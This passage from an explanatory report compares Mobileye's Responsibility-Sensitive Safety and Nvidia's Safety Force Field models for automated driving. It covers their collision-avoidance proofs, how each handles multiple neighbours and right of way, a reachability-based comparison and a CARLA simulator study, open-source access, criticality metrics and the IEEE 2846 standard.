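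1. A car's claimed set does not grow while the car carries out its safety procedure. In the table, a follower braking at 4 m/s² still comes to rest at the same place. The safety procedure therefore never makes the car's own term positive.
2. Every permitted action does at least as well as the safety procedure, so neither term is ever positive.
3. P starts at zero and cannot be negative. To rise above zero, it would need a positive term from one of the cars, so it stays at zero. The claimed sets never overlap, and the cars inside them never touch.

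When both cars in the table hold 20 m/s, the leader's motion reduces the overlap as fast as the follower's increases it, so the overlap does not change. The follower must still brake, because SFF's rule applies to each car's contribution separately. The leader could start braking at any moment, and its motion would then no longer offset the follower's.

RSS allows the gap to shrink for half a second because the safe distance already includes an allowance for the car's delay in responding. SFF never allows a car to make matters worse, so its proof assumes that the car acts at once. To apply SFF to a real car, which responds with a delay, Nister and colleagues project the other road users forward by the length of the delay, covering every state they could reach in that time. The car can predict its own state much more precisely from the commands it has already sent.

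Both proofs assume that other drivers behave within certain limits. A follower that obeys RSS will not hit the car in front, provided that the leader neither brakes harder than the assumed limit nor reverses. Hasuo gives the example of a comet that strikes the leader and stops it instantly, which no reasonable following distance allows for. SFF protects a follower under the same conditions.

The RSS proof takes the positions and speeds of other vehicles as given. Mobileye handles sensing errors separately, with redundant sensors and statistical tests. Ng states Nvidia's condition that perception and vehicle control must stay within their design margins. SFF uses the most pessimistic values within those margins, such as the shortest likely distance and the highest likely closing speed.

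If the assumptions hold and two cars still collide, at least one of them broke the rules, and both companies use this to assign blame. In RSS, the responsible party is the one that did not respond properly. Under Nvidia's patent application, a car is to blame if it raised the safety potential during the unbroken period before the crash in which the potential was above zero, or if it was in an unreasonable state, such as travelling far too fast. Fault is less prominent in Nvidia's introduction, but Nvidia's definition of it is close to Mobileye's.

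### Demands from several neighbours

A car in traffic has to follow its safety rules toward every neighbouring car at once, and a badly designed rule could make that impossible. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues consider a rule that a car should speed up a little when another car approaches fast from behind. If the car in front brakes at the same moment, the car in the middle must both speed up and slow down.

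RSS avoids this by defining every response relative to the car's own route rather than to the other vehicle. Each neighbour can only impose a limit, such as "brake by at least 4 m/s²" or "stop moving sideways". The car calculates the limits one neighbour at a time and obeys the strictest, which satisfies the rest. The drawback is that a car following RSS never has to make room for a tailgater, even when there is plenty of road ahead.

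SFF has a similar safeguard. At least one action always remains, however many constraints apply, because the safety procedure is the same whoever the neighbours are and always passes the comparison with each of them. If a vehicle pushes in from one side, the car may swerve away or brake, but if vehicles push in from both sides, it can only brake hard and follow its lane. The car may also accelerate away from a tailgater if nothing ahead prevents it, but it is not required to.

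The two companies solved this problem in the same way. Each made the emergency response independent of the other vehicle, and each checks road users in pairs to keep the computation manageable. Shashua's accusation of imitation is plausible on this point, though engineers who needed a rule that works among many road users might well have arrived at the same design on their own.

### Right of way

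Both companies use "right of way is given, not taken" to mean roughly that a driver with priority may not insist on it when someone is already in the way. But Mobileye includes priority in its safety model, while Nvidia handles it in a separate layer of software above SFF.

Suppose a car on a side road is approaching a main road at 10 m/s, with the same limits as before. While it is more than 20.4 m from the junction, it can respond and stop before reaching it, so the situation is safe under RSS no matter how close the traffic on the main road is. Once it is closer than that, RSS requires it to brake unless it and the car on the main road are otherwise certain to miss each other. The car on the main road may drive on normally.

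SFF gives much the same result without taking into account who has priority. If we ignore reaction time, the side-road car's claimed set ends 12.5 m ahead of it. Until the car is that close to the junction, its claimed set doesn't reach the main road, so the car there can proceed. If the side-road car comes closer without slowing, the two claimed sets may overlap, and then both cars usually have to brake hard.

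The models differ most when someone without priority appears too late for the car to avoid hitting them. Nistér and colleagues give the example of a pedestrian who suddenly steps out, perhaps against a red light. SFF still requires the car to brake. Under RSS, the car is not responsible if the pedestrian entered the road inside its safe distance, and it must evade only if some manoeuvre would avoid the collision altogether. Read literally, RSS does not require a car to brake merely to make an unavoidable impact less severe. RSS does not forbid such braking, and any sensible manufacturer would program the car to do it, but SFF has the better rule here.

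Suppose a car enters a junction on green, the queue ahead stops, and the lights change while the car is still in the middle. Another car approaches on the crossing road at 20 m/s with a green light. In RSS, the light gives the approaching car's route priority, but this matters only while the other car can still stop before the junction. Because the stuck car is already inside, it counts as a vehicle in front, and the approaching car must respond once it is within 65.4 m. In SFF, the stuck car claims the patch of road it stands on, and the approaching car must be braking by the time it is 50 m away. The approaching car stops in time under both models, but under SFF it can do so without reading the lights.

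The driver who blocked the junction is not at fault under either model. Nistér and colleagues admit that a vehicle can drive into a junction, stop there and still obey SFF, since standing still is always allowed. They leave this to the yielding layer, which should keep a car from constraining anyone who has priority, with enough margin to make the car's intention clear. RSS similarly lets a car without priority enter, as long as the approaching car has room to stop. Priority in RSS determines who must brake once there is a conflict, but the planner must still follow the traffic rules.

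Keeping priority out of SFF also lets engineers validate the collision check on its own. Under RSS, a car that misreads a red light as green might drive on normally. It would still have to evade once another driver seemed to be breaking the rules, but by then it would have lost time.

The trade-off is that Nvidia defines yielding less exactly than Mobileye does. A car may turn correctly out of a side road, then meet a stationary vehicle and hold up the traffic behind. At some point its duty to yield becomes the other drivers' duty to slow down, but Nistér and colleagues concede that when this shift occurs is hard to define as precisely as collision avoidance. RSS does define it. Once both cars are on the same route and the situation is not dangerous, the ordinary rules for one car following another apply.

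### The complaint about the missing procedure

Nvidia's introduction dated March 2019 has separate safety procedures for motorways, car parks and inattentive pedestrians. It also covers a car on a bend and a car that has to line up with the road in the middle of a lane change. This is more than the single simple example that Shashua, in the editorial for Mobileye, complained was all Nvidia's paper gave.

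The file name of the copy on Nvidia's website includes "updated", so Shashua may have read a shorter version. But even this copy describes the procedures in words and drawings, without braking rates, an equation for the steering or the exact speed at which one procedure should replace another. It refers readers to a separate paper for the precise mathematics. An engineer could understand SFF from the introduction but could not have reproduced Nvidia's version.

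The patent application, published on 8 August 2019, more than four months after the editorial, supplied much of what was missing. It defines the simplest procedure with an equation that keeps the car's direction fixed and its deceleration between two limits. It adds the option of steering to the side of the road at low speed. In one example, a car travelling at 60 mph stops in three seconds under the harder braking profile and four under the gentler one, which works out to average decelerations of about 8.9 and 6.7 m/s². Nvidia offers these figures as illustrations, not recommended values.

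The developer documentation is more specific. NVIDIA's *Safety Force Field Interface* lists three procedures: hold the steering angle and stop, go straight and stop, or line up with the road and stop. A related page, *Safety Force Field*, has a 2019–2020 copyright notice, so this version of the documentation is also later than the editorial. The settings include a distance margin and a threshold for confidence in measured speeds, but not a braking rate, unless it is among the vehicle's general properties.

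Shashua was therefore wrong if he meant that SFF had no safety procedure, but largely right that Nvidia had not published enough detail in March 2019. RSS was more explicit then, because its October 2018 revision gave formulas for the response in each situation. A car under SFF rarely has to carry out the safety procedure, because the planner can choose any action that compares well with it. Shashua's further complaint, that the example he found would be a useless way to drive, overlooks this.

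The flexibility causes a problem that Shashua did not raise. To calculate the safety potential, a car must assume a procedure for every other road user as well as its own. If one manufacturer's cars hold the steering wheel still while another's expect those cars to line up with the lane, each will project the wrong claimed set for the other, and the proof will no longer cover the two cars. Manufacturers would have to agree on the procedures before SFF could serve as a common standard.

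## How researchers compared the two models

Few researchers have compared the two models directly. A group at Nvidia translated both into the same mathematics, and a group at Yonsei University in South Korea ran versions of both in a driving simulator. Most other researchers who needed a formal safety model picked one, usually RSS.

### Both models in one framework

Leung, Bajcsy and colleagues (2021), in *Towards Data-Driven Synthesis of Autonomous Vehicle Safety Concepts*, express both models in Hamilton-Jacobi reachability, a theory of which states can lead to a collision. The theory treats two cars as players in a game. The calculation starts from the states in which the cars are already in contact and works backwards in time. If the cars could get from an earlier state into one of those within, say, two seconds, the earlier state is unsafe too. Every combination of positions, directions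 and speeds receives a value, V, which is the closest the two cars will come to each other within the time considered. A negative value means that they collide. V satisfies this equation:

∂V/∂t + min{0, max_a min_b ∇V · f(z, a, b)} = 0, with V(z, 0) = ℓ(z)

- z is the state of both cars together.
- a and b are the steering and acceleration of the first and second car.
- f is the rate at which z changes under those controls.
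- ℓ is the distance between the two bodies, negative where they overlap.

The first car picks a to keep the distance large, and the second picks b to make it small. Taking the minimum with zero means V can only fall as the calculation extends further into the future, so V reflects the closest approach.

Different assumptions about what the cars want and which controls they may use produce different models of danger. Leung and colleagues fit several into the framework, including these:

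| Model | Controls each car may use | What the calculation looks for |
|---|---|---|
| Worst-case game | Anything physically possible | A collision that one car can force although the other tries to avoid it |
| Forward reachable sets | Anything physically possible | Any pair of movements that collides |
| SFF | Stopping manoeuvres from the safety procedure | Any pair of manoeuvres that collides |
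| RSS | One fixed deceleration along the lane and one across it | Whether those decelerations lead to a collision |
| Constant motion | Present speed and steering | Whether the cars collide if nothing changes |

SFF searches through pairs of stopping manoeuvres, whereas RSS needs no search because it gives each car only one. In a single lane this makes no difference, because SFF's worst pair combines the same two braking rates that RSS fixes. The paper omits RSS's response time for brevity, but notes that letting the set of controls change over time could restore the delay. The models differ once the cars also move sideways, because RSS treats forward and sideways motion independently.

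The translation captures when a state is dangerous much better than it captures what the cars must then do. In the framework, a car may take any action that stops V from falling, which resembles SFF's comparison of actions. In RSS, the required response depends on which distance became too short last, and this rule has no obvious counterpart in the framework.

Leung and colleagues argue that the existing models handle responsibility too rigidly because they assume that everyone follows a prescribed policy in an emergency. They also argue that the models take too little account of context. For example, a driver who briefly crosses into the oncoming lane to get round a blockage may be acting reasonably, but the same manoeuvre on a clear road would be reckless. Fog and ice should also change what counts as safe. In one of their examples, a car merges into a motorway lane where another car is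 already travelling fast. They allow the car in the lane less steering and acceleration than the merging car, which changes the shape of the set of unsafe states so that the merging car has to leave more room.

The criticism about responsibility is a little unfair to RSS, because RSS distinguishes between the car that cuts in and the car behind it. But RSS fixes that distinction in advance and gives no guidance to an engineer who wants to relax it beside a blocked lane. The criticism about context seems right for both models. A manufacturer can lower the braking limits for ice, but neither model determines by how much.

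Three of the four authors worked at Nvidia, and the fourth, Andrea Bajcsy of the University of California, Berkeley, did the work as an Nvidia intern. They thank Julia Ng and David Nistér, who co-authored SFF, for discussions. However, they do not promote SFF in the paper, and they write that they do not "purport to resolve which proposed safety concept, if any, is best".

### Learning the limits from drivers

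A year later, three of the same researchers carried out part of this programme. In *Learning Autonomous Vehicle Safety Concepts from Demonstrations*, Leung, Veer and colleagues (2022) took data from a motorway scenario in which cars weave past each other, and learned from it the range of steering and acceleration people use while avoiding collisions. They then solved the game again, assuming that the other driver would stay within that range. This avoids the main fault of the worst-case game, which treats a car in the next lane as a threat because it could swerve at any moment.

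Leung and colleagues compared the learned model with three others: the worst-case game, constant motion, and "Brake", in which both cars brake as hard as they can in a straight line. "Brake" represents the companies' approach, and they cite both RSS and SFF as its inspiration. On recordings of real traffic on the US 101 motorway in Los Angeles, "Brake" gave the highest average value of V, 4.96, compared with 4.42 for the learned model and 4.30 for the worst-case game. They call it the most optimistic of the four and warn that this could make a car overconfident. However, the recordings contain no collisions, and "Brake" was the only model that never rated a moment as unsafe, so its optimism did no harm on this data.

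The optimism comes from the paper's simplification and should not be read as a judgment of RSS or SFF. Neither model assumes that the car behind will brake as hard as it can. Two cars that brake equally hard from the same speed need no gap, but RSS and SFF both require one in the earlier example. Because the paper treats the two models as one, it also cannot show how they differ.

### The simulator test at Yonsei University

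Won, Park and Kim set out to compare the two models in *Comparative study of Safe Autonomous Driving Fumula* (2022), a short conference paper in Korean. They described RSS as very conservative, and mentioned worries that cars obeying it would cause congestion and that people might reject automated cars that behave too differently from human drivers. To examine this, they used a neural network trained on traffic data to compare RSS's distances and speeds with those of motorway drivers, but they published no figures. They had not simulated SFF because they were still converting Nvidia's mathematics into program code.

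Later that year, a larger group from the same university, Suk, Kim and colleagues (2022), presented a working version of Safety Force Field in *Rationale-aware Autonomous Driving Policy utilizing Safety Force Field implemented on CARLA Simulator*. They wrote it from scratch because Nvidia does not publish its source code. They tested it in CARLA, an open-source driving simulator that Kaur, Taghavi and colleagues (2021), in *A Survey on Simulators for Testing Self-Driving Cars*, had rated as one of the two best for testing a complete driving system. They compared their car with one using RSS, one using CARLA's built-in autopilot and one with no driving policy.

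The test took place in a small simulated town with nine crossroads and 50 other vehicles, from saloon cars to fire engines. Suk and colleagues set the aggression of the other vehicles at four levels. At the lowest level, these vehicles always heeded their surroundings and the traffic lights. At higher levels, they sometimes changed lanes without regard for anyone beside them or drove through a red light. Each policy had 50 runs at each level, and each run lasted 5,000 timesteps or until the test car was in a collision. The table gives the averages for the three cars with a driving policy.

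| Aggression | Arrivals: autopilot | Arrivals: RSS | Arrivals: SFF | Accident-free timesteps: autopilot | Accident-free timesteps: RSS | Accident-free timesteps: SFF |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.92 | 0.30 | 1.40 | 1,690 | 2,115 | 2,495 |
| Low | 0.86 | 0.40 | 1.36 | 1,506 | 2,427 | 2,287 |
| Intermediate | 0.78 | 0.26 | 1.24 | 1,436 | 2,173 | 2,050 |
| High | 0.52 | 0.44 | 1.00 | 1,332 | 2,594 | 1,886 |

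The SFF car reached between two and five times as many destinations as the RSS car. The RSS car went longer without an accident at three of the four levels of aggression, although at two of them the difference was only about 6%. It reached fewer destinations than the plain autopilot at every level, which fits the worry that RSS is too cautious for town traffic. At the highest level, it needed about 5,900 timesteps per arrival, against 1,900 for the SFF car. This makes its safety record less impressive, because a car that spends much of its time waiting has fewer chances to have an accident.

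Some of the figures look like noise. The RSS car did best on both measures when the other vehicles were most aggressive, which is hard to explain. The paper gives no margins of error. The gap in arrivals is probably too large and consistent to be chance, but chance may well explain the 6% differences in accident-free time.

At least half the runs in every row ended in a collision, even in the rows where the other vehicles behaved. The best average was 2,594 timesteps, so at most 25 of those 50 runs can have lasted the full 5,000. The proofs behind RSS and SFF cover only collisions among road users who obey the model, so the crashes do not refute them, but they do suggest that these programs did not closely match the models in the proofs.

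The SFF car in particular differed from Nvidia's design. Nvidia's SFF checks the actions of a separate planner, and Suk and colleagues compare it to a "panic button". They instead built a complete driving policy. A neural network predicts the accelerations of all the vehicles from their states and a map, and these predictions determine the claimed sets. The safety potential is the area where the sets overlap. One controller uses it to choose the car's acceleration, while another steers along an imaginary centre line. In Nvidia's model, a claimed set must contain every stopping manoeuvre in the safety procedure, and the proof depends on this. A network trained to predict what vehicles will do does not guarantee it, and may well produce smaller sets that let the car drive less cautiously.

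The description of the experiment also omits the RSS car's braking limits and response time. Different limits can more than double the required gap, so some of the car's slowness may come from its settings. The test supports the conclusion that a car can use the safety potential to drive through traffic about as safely as one version of RSS and get further, but it does not establish that Nvidia's SFF would beat Mobileye's RSS.

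### Access to the code

Intel released an open-source library for RSS in 2019. It covers only part of the RSS paper, but it works with Python and CARLA. Nvidia provides its SFF software only to approved users, as part of a development kit for its own hardware and operating system. Suk and colleagues say this is why researchers have used the software relatively little. Anyone without Nvidia's approval who wants to test SFF has to write their own version from Nvidia's papers, so their results depend on how they interpret those papers.

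That probably explains much of the imbalance in later research. No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have tested both models on the same scenarios. *SafeCast* (2025), a paper on predicting other vehicles' movements, comes closest, but it compares the models only in words. It prefers RSS for its explicit, easily interpreted rules and describes SFF as a "dynamic force field" concerned mainly with keeping distances. This description leaves out SFF's claimed sets and stopping manoeuvres, which are as explicit as RSS's distances once an engineer has chosen them.

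Other recent work uses RSS alone. Abouelazm, Michel and colleagues (2025), in *Balancing Progress and Safety*, cite both models as inspiration but build on RSS. They trained simulated cars by trial and error, with a penalty for risk based on RSS's distances, and cut collisions at junctions without traffic lights by 21% on average compared with other reward schemes. *Extending Responsibility-Sensitive Safety for the Assessment of Offloaded Autonomous Driving Services* (2026) applies RSS to cars that offload some of their computing to outside machines. The simulated cars were safer when RSS decided whether they could offload, but they offloaded less, especially at junctions, where dangerous situations were more common. *ScenePilot* (2026), a method for generating difficult test scenarios, starts from RSS and describes its safe distances as intentionally conservative. These studies show that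 RSS is useful and somewhat cautious, but not whether SFF would have done better.

### The safety potential as a measure of danger

Engineers who test automated cars also need to rank situations by how dangerous they are. *Criticality Metrics for Automated Driving* lists 43 measures, including SFF's safety potential and RSS's test for a dangerous situation. The catalogue's online entry, Criticality Metrics' *Safety Potential (SP)*, puts the potential on an ordinal scale, so a higher number means a worse situation, but twice the number doesn't necessarily mean twice the danger. The entry gives no target values for separating a pass from a failure. It rates the potential as highly valid within the time the stopping manoeuvres take, but adds that this depends greatly on how the engineer defines the potential, and that no empirical analysis is available.

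The catalogue includes a worked example of choosing measures that could identify the most dangerous versions of a left turn across oncoming traffic. The researchers vary two quantities in simulation, compute a measure of danger for each run, and search for the worst combination. They rule out RSS because it gives only a yes or no, and the search needs graded values to move toward more dangerous runs. The safety potential meets that requirement, but they rule it out at the next step because they could not be certain enough that it measures real danger.

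The example compares the models on a job that neither company designed them for, but it identifies a practical advantage of SFF that nobody has yet backed with data. The catalogue also lists known weaknesses of RSS, such as its treatment of slopes, changing road surfaces and uncertain perception. It lists no comparable weaknesses for SFF, perhaps because fewer people have looked for them.

### The IEEE standard

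Mobileye had hoped the industry would adopt RSS as a standard. IEEE 2846-2022, which the engineering association IEEE published in April 2022, instead sets out what any safety-related model must assume about other road users. In an overview from January of that year, IEEE (2022) defines such a model as a representation of driving behaviour based on assumptions about what others can reasonably be expected to do. The model may consist of equations, general rules or a set of behaviours for particular scenarios. RSS and SFF both fit this definition, although the overview names neither.

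For several common situations, the standard lists the properties of other road users that a developer must consider. When the automated car is following another, the developer must allow for the hardest braking of the car in front. When another car is behind it, the developer must consider how fast that car might accelerate, how weakly it might brake and how long it might take to respond. RSS's formula for the safe distance uses the same quantities. A developer using SFF would have to add the response time, which the pure model leaves out.

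RSS also seems to have influenced the standard's wording. The overview lists examples of attributes that safety models may share, including defining "proper responses" and distinguishing between the road user who starts a conflict and the one who responds. "Proper response" is Mobileye's term, and the distinction describes RSS much better than SFF, which applies one test to both cars. But these attributes are in the informative part of the standard, which imposes no requirements, so a model doesn't have to include them.

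Jack Weast of Intel, Mobileye's owner, chaired the IEEE 2846 group for more than two years. By June 2022 he had stepped down, and Francesca Favaro of the robotaxi company Waymo was acting chair (IEEE, 2022). Nvidia also contributed to the standard, according to its 2025 safety report. Hasuo had cited IEEE 2846 as a notable case of people advocating RSS in standardisation, but the finished standard leaves companies free to choose another model.

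The IEEE working group's web page states that the standard does not guarantee the safety of the overall system. The standard also excludes errors in perception and prediction. A separate 2024 recommended practice covers how developers can find suitable values for their assumptions.

Regulators had set very few such values when IEEE compiled its overview. The overview cites a German rule that allows an automated car to assume that vehicles ahead brake at no more than 10 m/s².
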